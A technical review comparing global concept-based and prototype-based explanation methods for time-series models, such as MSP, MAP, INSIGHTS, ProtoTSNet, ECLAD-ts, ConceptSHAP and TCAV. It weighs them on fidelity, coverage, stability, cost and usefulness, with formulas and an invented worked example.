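# Comparing global concept-based explanation methods for time-series models on fidelity, coverage and usefulness

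## What a global concept-based explanation of a time-series model is

A time-series model takes a sequence of measurements over time and outputs either a class, such as "fault" or "normal", or a forecast of later values. A global concept-based explanation describes how such a model makes its predictions across a whole dataset, in terms of recurring patterns that a person can recognise, such as a spike, a slow drift or the shape of a healthy heartbeat. Researchers developed these explanations mainly for neural networks, which often classify signals accurately but whose weights people cannot interpret as reasons for a prediction.

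Engineers need explanations of a model's predictions when failures are rare. In *Interpretable Fault Prediction for CERN Energy Frontier Colliders*, a doctoral thesis on particle accelerators, Obermair (2024) notes that each kind of hardware fault occurs too rarely for statistical tests alone to validate a model's predictions. An engineer has to find out which feature of the signal a prediction relies on and judge whether it is a real precursor of failure or a coincidence in the recordings.

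### From one prediction to the whole model

*Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) defines a time series as an ordered set of *m* observations, each consisting of *d* real numbers. The series is univariate if *d* = 1 and multivariate if *d* is larger, in which case each of the *d* component series is a channel. For example, a pump with a vibration sensor and a thermometer, each read 1,000 times, gives a series with *m* = 1,000 and *d* = 2. A time-series classifier is a function *f*, fitted to labelled series, that maps a new series to a probability for each class. One can typically query *f* at will, for instance with a copy of a signal with a spike removed, and many explanation methods rely on this.

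A global explanation has to hold for a model's decisions across the dataset, whereas a local explanation accounts for a single prediction. Obermair gives the example of a simulated machine signal that a model classifies as faulty, in which a downward spike indicates the fault. A local explanation could be the curve with the part that influenced the output shaded, another recorded signal with the same spike, or an artificial signal with the spike but without the noise. Each of these accounts for that one signal and possibly no other.

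Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026) argue in *L2GTX* that a global view of a model can reveal systematic patterns, biases and failure modes. A collection of local explanations does not provide a global explanation by itself. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clinician assessing a model that predicts blood pressure. She will not go through the whole dataset, and if she looks at whichever cases are to hand, she may miss the sudden drops that matter most. Averaging importance scores across the dataset can also blur effects that depend on a particular event and its context. Eini Porat and colleagues give this as the reason that the global, averaged version of an existing forecasting explainer had lower fidelity. Most methods and most of the evidence concern classifiers; *INSIGHTS* is unusual in covering forecasts.

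Some explanations called "global" describe the classes in the data more than the model. *Guided by Stars* (2025) presents a classifier whose concepts are formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and duration. Its local explanations score how much each formula contributed to one output. Its global explanations list the conditions that characterise each class, and are designed to leave out biases the model may introduce during prediction. This is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the classes, but an auditor looking for the model's biases needs an explanation that includes them.

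### Concepts and prototypes

There is no agreed definition of a concept. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) reports that in image analysis the term most often means something one can put into words, such as "ear" or "fluffy ear". For time series, *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) defines concepts as human-understandable patterns that the model has learned to distinguish. Obermair defines a concept as explanatory data with all the properties a person needs to reach the same decisions as the model.

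These definitions can pick out different things. A group of internal activations may strongly affect the output without matching anything a person recognises in a plot, and the model may ignore a spike that is obvious to every technician. It seems better to define a concept only as a recurring pattern that a person can recognise and that an explanation uses as its unit. Whether the model relies on that pattern is a question of fidelity, to be measured separately.

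*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) divides concept-based methods in general by whether the concepts come from people or from an algorithm. In concept testing, people name a pattern beforehand, collect or construct signals that contain it, and check whether it influences the model. In concept extraction, an algorithm finds the patterns, usually by clustering the model's internal activations. Holzapfel and colleagues object to testing because labelling takes effort and expertise, and because a test can only confirm patterns that somebody thought of. If a model has learned a shortcut, such as relying on a calibration pulse that happens to precede most recorded faults, nobody will have labelled it. Extraction could find the pulse, but someone would still have to recognise it in the resulting cluster.

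A prototype is a typical series, recorded or synthesised, that represents a group of inputs the model treats alike. Obermair, however, reserves the word for synthesised series and calls a recorded one an "example". Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, allow both, but require that each prototype closely resemble a data instance and that the set of prototypes represent the entire dataset. This excludes series chosen for being close to the boundary between two classes, even though they can be informative about a model.

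A prototype also does not show which of its features the model uses. If the prototype for "fault" is a curve with a spike at step 50, the model could be responding to the spike, to its position, or to the slightly raised level of the curve after it. The reader has to compare prototypes to find out, whereas a concept with a marked location at least identifies the relevant stretch of the signal.

### Built-in or post-hoc, model-specific or model-agnostic

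A built-in explanation, often called "ante-hoc", is part of the model's own architecture. For example, a network might classify a signal by measuring its distance to a few learned prototypes, so showing the prototypes and distances shows the actual computation. Monke and colleagues therefore treat such models as complete by design with respect to their own reasoning. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model, so it can be wrong about the model. Its advantage is that the model does not have to be retrained or replaced, which matters when a plant already runs a classifier that its operators are satisfied with.

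Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs and works for any classifier. Model-specific methods work only with certain kinds of model, such as a neural network whose activations or gradients they can read. Theissler and colleagues count every built-in explanation as model-specific because it can explain only the model it belongs to. Post-hoc methods can be either model-agnostic or model-specific.

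Researchers disagree about whether a global explanation method should work with any model or draw on a model's internals. Mekonnen and colleagues criticise the few global methods for time series for being largely tied to particular architectures. Eini Porat and colleagues add that deep networks and regression models are often used in the same field, and a method that works for only one of them cannot be used to compare them. Holzapfel and colleagues warn that an explanation that does not reflect how the model encodes its input may miss the shortcuts a user is looking for. Their objection seems strongest against explanations that only summarise the data. It seems weaker against methods that alter the input and record how the output changes, because these can also reveal a shortcut if the right stretch of signal is altered. Users without access to a model's internals can only use methods that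 do not require it.

### Why time series are harder to explain than images

Most patterns in a curve have no ready names. Theissler and colleagues point out that anyone can understand and verify the explanation that an image classifier recognises a rooster by its comb, while a time series often means little without domain knowledge. In ECG200, a public dataset of single heartbeats that Obermair uses, a high peak and a short recovery from the minimum that follows distinguish a normal beat from an ischemic one (a beat of a heart muscle short of blood). Cardiologists call the peak R, the minimum S and the end of the recovery T, but most other people see only wiggly lines of roughly the same shape in both classes.

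Timing is a further obstacle. Mekonnen and colleagues list strong dependence between neighbouring measurements, events of variable length, and patterns that shift position from one series to the next. A time step has no fixed meaning across recordings, unlike the column "age" in a table of patients. The same valve fault may appear at step 50 in one recording and at step 400 in another, so averaging importance scores step by step over a dataset spreads one sharp pattern into a faint band. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods that score the influence of each input value on a prediction, also assume that the values are independent, and Theissler and colleagues point out that adjacent observations in a time series violate this assumption. Shifts in position matter less when the recordings are aligned beforehand, as in ECG200, where every series starts near the R peak.

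The channels of a machine recording may come from different kinds of sensor, whereas the red, green and blue values of a pixel all describe the same spot in a scene. Holzapfel and colleagues stress that the importance of these channels can differ at the same time step. A spike in the motor current and a spike in the temperature may push the output in different directions, so "a spike" is an incomplete concept for a multivariate model unless it specifies the channel.

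Some features of a time series cannot be seen in its plotted curve. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, give the dominant frequency of a signal as an example. They also note that time series have no clear equivalent of blacking out part of a photograph to test whether a classifier depended on it. Setting part of a vibration signal to zero does not remove information in the same way, because zero is also a reading and may mean that the machine has stopped.

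All this makes it hard for laypeople to check an explanation by eye, and specialists sometimes struggle too. A heatmap colours each part of the input by its importance score. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, call heatmaps on time series rather hard to interpret even for experts, and *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023), a survey, finds many explanations far from intuitive for users without technical training. Theissler and colleagues report a small test in which two medical doctors judged highlighted sections of heartbeat recordings. The doctors saw no medical significance in them because the highlighting never covered an entire interval of the kind doctors reason with. On a second dataset, they accepted about half of the explanations. Two doctors are a very small sample, but their complaint suggests that scattered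 time points were the wrong unit of explanation, which is a reason to try whole patterns.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a model labels 40 of 100 machine signals "fault" and the other 60 "normal". A spike triggers 30 of the fault labels and a slow drift triggers the other 10.

In explanation A, a spike means "fault" and everything else means "normal". Explanation B adds a drift concept, so either a spike or a drift means "fault". But the drift concept is somewhat too broad and also matches 5 signals that the model labels "normal".

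| Invented signals | Number | Model's label | Label under A | Label under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a spike | 30 | fault | fault | fault |
| With a slow drift | 10 | fault | normal | fault |
| Matched by B's drift concept, though the model does not react | 5 | normal | normal | fault |
| All others | 55 | normal | normal | normal |
| Agreement with the model | 100 | | 90 | 95 |

Always answering "normal" would match the model's label on 60 signals, so A's agreement on 90 is less impressive than it sounds. A recovers 30 of the 40 labels that the constant answer gets wrong. B agrees with the model more often overall, and only B accounts for the drift faults. However, B's drift concept matches 15 signals, 5 of which the model labels "normal", whereas A marks a signal as a fault only when the model does too.

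An evaluator compares the explanation with the model's label, not with the true condition of the machine. If the 10 drifting signals came from a sensor that was warming up and the machines were fine, B would still be the better account of the model, and it would reveal the model's mistake. In this example the triggers are known, but nobody has a list of the patterns that drive a real trained model's decisions, so an evaluator has to estimate fidelity indirectly.

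### Five criteria and why they diverge

Five criteria serve to compare explanations of this kind:

- Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well the explanation reproduces what the model does.
- Coverage is the share of the model's inputs or decisions that the explanation accounts for.
- Stability is how little the explanation changes when one repeats the procedure or varies its settings slightly.
- Cost is the computing time, memory and human labour that it takes to produce the explanation.
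- Usefulness is how much the explanation improves what people can do, such as predicting the model's output for a new signal.

A high score on one of these does not guarantee a high score on the others. The constant answer "normal" requires no computation and never changes from run to run, so it scores very well on computation and stability, but it explains nothing. A set of 40 rules, each matching exactly one of the fault signals, would agree with the model on all 100 signals and account for every fault, but it would not tell a technician what the model will do with a new signal.

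Stability depends partly on the procedure, so a single result is not enough to judge it. Suppose a method starts from random values and produces A on one run and B on the next. Each explanation agrees with the model on at least 90 signals, but a user who has seen only A will believe that drift is irrelevant. Cost also interacts with the other properties. Asking experts to label drifts beforehand makes an explanation more expensive and probably easier to understand, but it also restricts the explanation to patterns the experts had in mind.

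Usefulness is the hardest to infer from the other four. A might serve a technician better than B because one rule is easier to remember, or it might serve her worse because it would leave her unprepared for every drift. We cannot tell which from the counts in the table. Monke and colleagues' ProtoScore benchmark computes quality scores for prototypes automatically. They evaluated seven of twelve desirable properties of explanations from earlier literature. They left out two of the others, fit to the user's needs and agreement with the user's prior knowledge, because only studies with people can assess them. They propose using the automatic scores to choose which explanations deserve an expensive user study, and do not claim that the scores can replace one.

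## Methods that explain with examples and prototypes

One way to describe a model is to show a few whole series that represent the rest. The difficult part is choosing them, which explanation by example, MSP, MAP and INSIGHTS each do by a fixed procedure. These methods differ in whether they show recorded signals or curves generated by a network, and in how much the model being explained influences the result.

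### Choosing recorded series by the model's activations

Explanation by example relies on the model's internal activations to decide which series resemble each other. Obermair turned a technique for explaining single predictions into a global one, for a convolutional network, which slides short filters along the series and registers how strongly each filter responds. The procedure has three steps:

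1. Run every series through the trained classifier and store the activations of its last convolutional layer.
2. Group these activations with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of *M* centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.
3. For each centre, find the recorded series whose activations lie closest to it, and show that series with its label.

Obermair set *M* to twice the number of classes, so the reader sees four curves for a two-class problem. The method is post-hoc and model-specific because it uses the activations of a trained classifier.

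Every curve shown is a real signal, so none of them can look impossible, but they also contain irrelevant detail. Obermair built an artificial dataset from four simple shapes and added random noise with an amplitude of up to 1.1. Any example from such a dataset includes its own noise, and the reader has to guess which fluctuations matter.

Clustering can also leave out a whole pattern. In the invented example of 30 spike faults and 10 drift faults, k-means might put all 40 into one cluster. The series nearest to the centre would then probably contain a spike, so the explanation would not show drift. More clusters would help, but nobody knows in advance how many are needed to represent the model's behaviour.

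### Training prototypes together with the classifier

A synthesised prototype can leave out noise. MSP ("model-specific prototype") learns such prototypes while it learns to classify. Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019) adapted it from an image classifier in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) presented that classifier in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*.

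An encoder compresses a series $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, its code $\mathrm{enc}(x)$, and a decoder turns a code back into a series. Together they form an autoencoder, and the space of codes is the latent space. The prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are points in this space, and training adjusts them like any other weights. In the design of Li and colleagues, a prototype layer computes the squared distance from $\mathrm{enc}(x)$ to each prototype, and a final layer turns weighted sums of these distances into class probabilities. With one prototype per class and suitable fixed weights in the final layer, the model picks the class of the nearest prototype. Usually the network learns the final layer's weights, so each distance can affect the probability of every class.

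Gee and colleagues train all the parts at once by minimising

$$L = E + \lambda_R R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2 + \lambda_{pd}\,PDL,$$

where the factors $\lambda$ set the weight of each term:

- $E$ is the classification error (cross-entropy), which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability.
- $R$ is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between a series and its decoded copy.
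- $R_1$ takes each prototype's squared distance to the nearest encoded training series and averages over the prototypes. Minimising it keeps prototypes close to real data.
- $R_2$ takes each training series' squared distance to the nearest prototype and averages over the series. Minimising it gathers the data around the prototypes.
- $PDL$, the prototype diversity loss, penalises prototypes that crowd together.

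The first four terms come from Li and colleagues. Gee and colleagues added the last because the prototypes drifted towards extreme cases at the edge of the data when classes overlapped. They define it as $1/(\log \bar{d} + \varepsilon)$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average squared distance between a prototype and its closest neighbour among the other prototypes, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. As printed, the formula works as intended only while $\bar{d}$ stays above about 1. Below that, the logarithm is negative and the term lowers the loss instead of raising it, so training could settle with $\bar{d}$ just under 1. *Interpreting What Typical Fault Signals Look Like via Prototype-matching* (2024) uses a similar five-part loss for fault signals, with a term that maximises the minimum distance between prototypes.

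The diversity term helped modestly, depending on its weight. When Gee and colleagues used ten prototypes to classify heartbeat recordings of preterm infants into three degrees of slowing, the term raised accuracy from 92.1% to 93.1%. It also raised a score for how well the prototypes covered the three classes from 0.78 to its maximum of 1. For pauses in breathing, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3% at one weight but fell to 77.1% at twice that weight.

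After training, the decoder converts each prototype into a curve. Li and colleagues argue that such explanations are faithful to what the network computes. This is true of the distances in the latent space, but readers compare the curves by eye, and two series that look alike in a plot can have latent codes that are far apart.

The curve may also resemble no real signal. The decoder learns only from the codes of training series, so its output for a point between them may be implausible. $R_1$ reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Gee and colleagues found that a small number of prototypes decoded almost perfectly, but that using many improved accuracy and produced noisy curves. Obermair suggests that this happens because an encoder that learns to classify discards detail the decoder needs to reconstruct the signal. In his study with 73 people, MSP prototypes that differed too much from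 the true shapes misled the participants.

Getting an MSP explanation also requires replacing the existing classifier, and Obermair found that training with the combined loss did not always converge. However, he tested a reimplementation that reads the measurements directly, whereas Gee and colleagues gave the network pictures of the signals, as a clinician would see them.

### Deriving prototypes for a finished classifier

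*Example or Prototype?* (Obermair et al., 2023) proposes MAP (model-agnostic prototype), which trains a separate autoencoder and leaves the classifier $f$ unchanged. During training, the encoder maps each series to a code, and k-means finds *M* centres $c_1, \dots, c_M$ among the codes. The decoder reconstructs each series, and $f$ classifies the reconstruction. After training, the decoder turns each centre into a curve and $f$ labels it. MAP presents these labelled curves as the explanation.

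The loss has three terms:

$$L = R + \lambda_C C + \lambda_S S$$

$R$ is again the mean squared reconstruction error. $C$ compares the classifier's treatment of the original with its treatment of the copy:

$$C = -\sum_n \hat{y}_n \cdot \log f(\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_n))),$$

where $\hat{y}_n$ marks the class that $f$ assigns to the original series $x_n$. If $f$ labels a signal "fault" and gives its reconstruction a 90% probability of "fault", the signal adds about 0.11 to $C$. If the probability drops to 20%, it adds about 1.61. This term is how the model shapes the explanation. A reconstruction that misses one narrow spike has a small squared error, but it becomes expensive if the classifier depends on the spike. The autoencoder never needs the true labels.

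$S$ keeps the prototypes different from each other:

$$S = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} c_i^\top c_j$$

Obermair describes it as a penalty on prototypes that are not at right angles in the latent space. However, the penalty keeps falling as their dot products become negative, so it is lower for prototypes that point in opposite directions than for those at right angles.

For time series, Obermair set both weights to 1 and used a single-layer linear encoder with a three-layer decoder. The code length was five times the number of prototypes, so 20 for the usual four. He applied k-means to each batch of training data, trained every autoencoder five times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

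The method is not fully model-agnostic, because the autoencoder is trained using gradients and the gradient of $C$ passes through $f$. A neural network provides this gradient, but a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, does not. For such a model, one would have to approximate the gradient or drop $C$, and without $C$ the classifier has no influence on the shape of the prototypes.

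A test on images of handwritten digits partly shows what the terms do. The classifier only had to decide whether a digit was a 3, and MAP derived ten prototypes. With all terms, the prototypes showed every digit, though 4 and 9 overlapped somewhat. Without $S$, 1 appeared twice and 4 was missing. Without $C$, all the digits appeared but were less sharp. Without either term, the curves were blurry, 1 appeared twice and 8 was missing.

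This shows that the prototypes represent the data well, and Obermair takes it as validation. But the classifier's task did not require distinguishing sixes from sevens, so an explanation with separate prototypes for them describes the dataset in more detail than it describes the model's decision.

Readers of prototypes still have to work out which differences matter to the classifier, as an application at CERN shows. Radio-frequency cavities accelerate particles with an oscillating electric field, and electrical arcs called breakdowns interrupt their operation. Obermair explained a classifier that uses measured electron emissions to predict whether another breakdown will follow within 20 milliseconds. The "breakdown" prototype was noisier than the "healthy" one, higher between 1.25 and 1.5 microseconds, and lower between 1.55 and 1.9. SHAP scores marked only the earlier interval as relevant,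 but an engineer who saw only the prototypes might have attributed the prediction to the later one.

Patterns that shift in time are likely to cause more trouble, although Obermair did not test this. Suppose half the fault signals have a spike of height 2 at step 50 and the other half have it at step 70. If they fall in one cluster, its centre is the average of their codes. For a linear encoder, leaving normalisation aside, this centre is the code of the average signal, which has two spikes of height 1 and resembles none of the real signals. The decoder is nonlinear and may output something else, but it was never trained on this code. Spare clusters could separate two spike positions, but there would not be enough of them to separate hundreds.

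The classifier in these experiments averages its filter responses over time, so it should react almost identically wherever the spike falls. The linear encoder treats each time step as a separate input, so its output can change when the spike moves. Obermair's user study could not reveal this problem, because ECG200 contains aligned heartbeats and the artificial dataset adds noise to fixed shapes. Explanation by example avoids the blur because it shows a recorded series, even when the cluster centre resembles no real series.

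### Selecting events that matter

INSIGHTS, the method for forecasting models by Eini Porat and colleagues, avoids averaging too, but it selects important events instead of typical cases. The input is a collection of series, and the method cuts a window around each time step $t$, with $b$ steps before it and $l-b$ steps after. Utility functions then score how important each window is. Eini Porat and colleagues offer three:

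- **Trend:** $U_t = W_h \max(Y_t, 0)^2 + W_\ell \max(-Y_t, 0)^2$, where $Y_t$ is the slope over the window. The user sets the weights. With $W_h = 1$ and $W_\ell = 3$, a slope of 2 scores 4 and a slope of −2 scores 12.
- **Abnormal values:** $U_r$ rises once a reading leaves the normal range and then levels off, so an extreme reading does not dominate merely because it is extreme.
- **Sudden change:** $U_{td} = (Y'_t - Y_t)^2$, where $Y'_t$ is the slope over the $b$ steps that lead up to $t$.

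Users can drop functions or write their own. Stock prices, for example, have no normal range, so $U_r$ makes little sense for them.

The selection balances these scores against diversity. INSIGHTS sorts the windows into one queue per utility function and begins with the function that has the highest score relative to its standard deviation. It takes the top window from that queue, then moves to the next function, picks a fixed number of its highest-scoring candidates, and discards any that overlap with windows already in the summary. It adds the remaining candidate whose nearest neighbour in the summary is farthest away, and continues through the functions until the summary reaches the requested size. The user can also request a few windows of median importance to see how the model handles routine stretches.

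The distance measure is dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of two curves to align them before comparing them, so a surge at step 51 counts as nearly the same event as one at step 50. Eini Porat and colleagues suspect that ProtoDash, an older method for selecting examples, treats these as different events, which would explain why its summaries contained overlapping examples.

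The reader sees the selected windows with the recorded curve and the model's forecast, and has to work out the pattern in the forecasts. In a user study, people who saw INSIGHTS summaries picked the right model slightly more often than people who saw ProtoDash summaries, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The three default functions score only the recorded signal, so two different models of the same data would get the same windows. This makes the models easy to compare, but a forecaster that fails only on quiet, normal stretches could look fine in the summary unless the median windows happen to show the failure. A utility function based on forecast error would make the selection depend on the model, but the user would have to decide beforehand that errors matter most.

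INSIGHTS also adds one window at a time without revising earlier choices, so it may not find the best combination. The default functions handle only one channel. Applying them to each channel separately is simple but misses events in which two channels change together, such as blood pressure falling while heart rate rises.

### Prototypes of parts of a series

A more recent built-in design uses short segments as prototypes. Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, define a prototype as *L* consecutive time steps across all channels. Their encoder preserves the time axis, so the model can compare each prototype with every stretch of that length in the encoded series. If $\delta$ is the distance between a prototype and a stretch, the similarity is

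$$\log\frac{\delta^2 + 1}{\delta^2 + \varepsilon},$$

which is large for a close match and near zero for a distant one. Only the best match in the series counts. The same valve fault at step 50 or at step 400 can therefore activate the same prototype, and nothing blurs.

Each cycle of ProtoTSNet's training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded segment from the training data, and then refits only the final layer, which maps similarities to classes. Because of the replacement step, each prototype shown to the reader is a segment of a real recording. On 30 public multichannel datasets, ProtoTSNet had an average accuracy rank of 3.90 among eight methods, the best of the three with built-in explanations. ROCKET, which offers no explanation, had the best rank overall, 2.73.

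Prototypes can still include irrelevant detail. Małkus and colleagues built a dataset in which only the first 40 of 100 time steps determine the class, yet one of the four prototypes covered a substantial part of the other 60. A partial match was enough to separate the classes, so training did not remove the irrelevant part. ProtoTSNet also calculates each channel's importance for the whole model but not for individual prototypes, so a reader cannot tell whether a segment matters for its motor current or its temperature.

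Prototypes can also duplicate each other or go unused. On Libras, a dataset of hand movements in 15 classes, Małkus and colleagues allowed two prototypes per class, and for some classes both covered essentially the same fragment of the same recording. The prototype most similar to a test series belonged to the correct class 90% of the time in the median class, but only 40% of the time in one class and 8% in another. The final layer weighs all the similarities, so it can still classify such series correctly, but for the 8% class, a reader who looks only at the best-matching prototype would nearly always see a movement from a different class.

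## Methods that explain with extracted concepts, named concepts and event rules

Other methods isolate a feature first and then estimate its influence, rather than leaving the reader to find the relevant feature in a prototype. The feature may come from clusters of the model's activations, a list written by a person, a mathematical decomposition of the signal, or a catalogue of simple events such as rises and peaks.

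### Clustering the activations at each time step

A convolutional network's early layers respond to short details of a series and its later layers to larger patterns. ECLAD-ts, which Holzapfel and colleagues adapted from an image method called ECLAD, combines several layers. For a series $x$ with $w$ time steps it builds the descriptor

$$d_x = [\,U(f_{l_1}(x)), \dots, U(f_{l_n}(x))\,],$$

where $f_l(x)$ are the activations of layer $l$. Deeper layers often have fewer time steps than the input, so $U$ stretches their activations back to $w$ steps by linear interpolation. The entry $d_x(b)$ then lists the response of every filter in the chosen layers around step $b$. Four layers with 128 filters each would give 512 numbers per time step.

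ECLAD-ts collects these lists from many series (at least 2,560 per model in the experiments) and groups them with k-means. Each cluster centre $\gamma_j$ defines a concept $c_j$. To show where the concept occurs in a series, the method computes a mask:

$$m_x^{c_j}(b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma_j \text{ is the centre nearest to } d_x(b), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reader sees the series with the masked stretches shaded. Every time step belongs to exactly one concept, so the background becomes a concept too. The background concept can be informative, since a model may label a signal "normal" because nothing interrupts its background.

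The importance score depends on how strongly the masked stretch affects the separation between classes. If $y = f(x)$ is the list of class outputs and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones of the same length, ECLAD-ts measures the separation as

$$g(y) = \lVert y\mathbf{1}^\top - \mathbf{1}y^\top \rVert_2.$$

The matrix inside the norm contains the difference between every pair of outputs, so with two classes $g$ is proportional to the gap $|y_1 - y_2|$. For each channel $p$, the method adds up the gradient of $g$ over the masked steps, averages the result over the $n_{c_j}$ series that contain the concept, and rescales:

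$$r_{x,p}^{c_j} = \sum_b \frac{\partial g(f(x))}{\partial x_p(b)}\, m_x^{c_j}(b), \qquad \hat r_p^{c_j} = \frac{1}{n_{c_j}} \sum_x r_{x,p}^{c_j}, \qquad I_p^{c_j} = \frac{\hat r_p^{c_j}}{\max_j |\hat r_p^{c_j}|}.$$

All channels share the same mask, but each has its own score, so a stretch can matter for its motor current and not for its temperature. The published formula doesn't specify whether the maximum is taken over one channel or all of them. If each channel has its own maximum, even a sensor that the model almost ignores will have a concept with a score of 1 or −1.

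Holzapfel and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as meaning that a concept helps the model tell the classes apart, a score near −1 as meaning that it makes the model less sure, and a score near 0 as meaning that it is unimportant. The original ECLAD used absolute values, which removed the sign. However, the sign has the intended meaning only if raising the signal strengthens the pattern. Suppose a model labels a signal "fault" because of a downward spike. Raising the values inside the spike makes it shallower and narrows the gap between the classes. The gradient is therefore negative, so the spike gets a negative score even though it is the reason for the model's confidence.

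Signed gradients can also cancel. A filter that detects a sudden jump responds to the difference between neighbouring values, so its gradient may be −1 just before the jump and +1 just after it. These sum to 0, whereas the absolute values used in ECLAD would sum to 2. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a pattern. Even a high score does not show which class the pattern favours, because $g$ treats all classes alike.

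The masks can still help with individual errors. In force recordings from a sheet-metal press, ECLAD-ts put the dip in the middle of the curve, the slopes before it and the background into separate clusters. For one misclassified recording, the masks indicated that the model had mistaken the slope of a class 0 recording for a class 1 slope. An engineer who recognised the cluster as slopes could then examine that slope. Someone also has to set the number of clusters. Holzapfel and colleagues tried values from 3 to 20 and chose which to show by inspecting the plots.

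### Learned concept vectors and input windows

ConceptSHAP, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues published in 2020, learns its concepts instead of clustering them. Each concept is a direction in the space of one layer's activations. The method describes an activation only by its similarity to these directions, and a small network approximates the full activation from the similarities. The rest of the classifier then predicts from this approximation. Training adjusts the directions so that these predictions stay accurate, and extra terms in the loss keep each direction close to real activations and different from the other directions.

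ConceptSHAP divides the credit among the $m$ concepts in the set $C$ with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{c_i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the completeness score, which measures how much of the classifier's accuracy remains when it uses only the concepts in $S$. The formula is equivalent to adding the concepts one at a time in every possible order and averaging the improvement from adding $c_i$.

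Holzapfel and colleagues could not get coherent importance scores from ConceptSHAP for several random seeds and numbers of concepts. They attribute this partly to redundancy, because if several concepts capture a pattern that is enough to solve the task, removing any one of them doesn't reduce accuracy. But exact Shapley values would split the credit equally among such concepts, since the first one in an ordering gets all the credit and each is equally likely to be first. Their approximation, which used 20 random iterations, may be a bigger cause. If each iteration draws one ordering of 20 equally good concepts, any given concept has a 36% chance of never coming first and so getting no credit.

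MultiVISION, by Younis, Zerr and Ahmadi, extracts concepts from the input by finding highly active neurons, cutting out the part of the series in each neuron's receptive field, and clustering these windows. In their reimplementation, Holzapfel and colleagues counted a neuron as highly active if its activation was in the top 1% of its layer. They scored each concept by how often it occurred in the class where it was most common, relative to the most frequent concept. Because this score measures occurrence rather than influence, a pulse that strongly activates one layer in every fault recording would score highly even if it had no effect on the later layers.

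The stretch of input that can affect a neuron is its receptive field, which grows with depth. If a network slides filters of lengths $k_1, \dots, k_n$ over the series one step at a time, without pooling, a neuron in layer $n$ has a receptive field of

$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (k_i - 1)$$

steps. Three layers with filters of length 7, 5 and 3 see 13 steps, and a window of 13 steps could well contain a single spike. For an InceptionTime network with 10 blocks, however, Holzapfel and colleagues give a receptive field of 343 steps, which is 171 on either side of the neuron's own position. A heartbeat in ECG200 has only 96 steps, so every neuron sees the whole heartbeat, wherever in the layer it sits. MultiVISION would then cluster entire series and could not separate a peak from the recovery after it. Even in a series of 500 steps, one window would cover more than two thirds of the recording.

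ECLAD-ts works with equally wide receptive fields, but it uses the position of the activation and ignores the window. This makes sense because convolution preserves order, so when a pattern moves along the series, the activations it causes move with it. But a neuron at step 200 can in principle respond to something at step 50, so the mask shows where the model responds, which is usually but not necessarily where the pattern is.

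### Testing concepts that people name

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), introduced by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues in 2018, starts from a pattern that somebody has already named. For a concept such as "slow drift", it needs one set of series with a drift and one without. The model processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations in a chosen layer $l$. The concept vector $v_C$ is the unit vector that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the examples with drift.

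TCAV then tests whether a small step in this direction would raise the output for class $k$. If $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the model that maps activations in layer $l$ to that output, the sensitivity of a series $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

The TCAV score is the share of series in the class whose sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

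If 30 of 40 fault signals have a positive sensitivity to drift, the score is 0.75. A score near 0 means a step towards the concept usually lowers the class output. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. A vector from a meaningless set of examples can also score highly, so TCAV users add a significance test.

Researchers have applied TCAV to EEG recordings of brain activity and to vibrations of rotating bearings. Holzapfel and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the examples. Experts can annotate recordings by hand, or researchers can modify recordings so that they contain the concept. Küsters, Schichtel and colleagues tested frequencies as concepts in 2020 and created the negative examples with handcrafted filters. Filtering takes less work than annotation and produces pairs of signals that differ mainly in the concept.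 But a filter can leave traces, for instance at the edges of the recording, and the linear classifier may learn to detect those instead of the concept.

Annotation has a similar weakness. If all the examples of drift come from one machine and all the counterexamples from others, the vector may represent the machine rather than drift. Annotators therefore also need to find counterexamples that match the examples in every other respect. An EEG specialist who can mark a known waveform may not know how else the recordings differ.

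Methods that use named concepts cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody thought of, such as the calibration pulse before most faults, even if the examples of each concept are flawless. TCAV scores also do not indicate that a concept is missing, because they do not add up to a total. Spikes could score 0.9 and drifts 0.8 while the model relied mainly on the pulse. Shapley values add up to $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$, which makes it possible to see how much of the model's accuracy the concepts fail to recover.

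TCAV also assumes that a flat boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it. If rising and falling drifts produce activations on opposite sides of the ordinary signals, no single direction represents "drift". For such cases, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions in 2022, which allow a curved boundary but require the same kind of labelled examples as TCAV.

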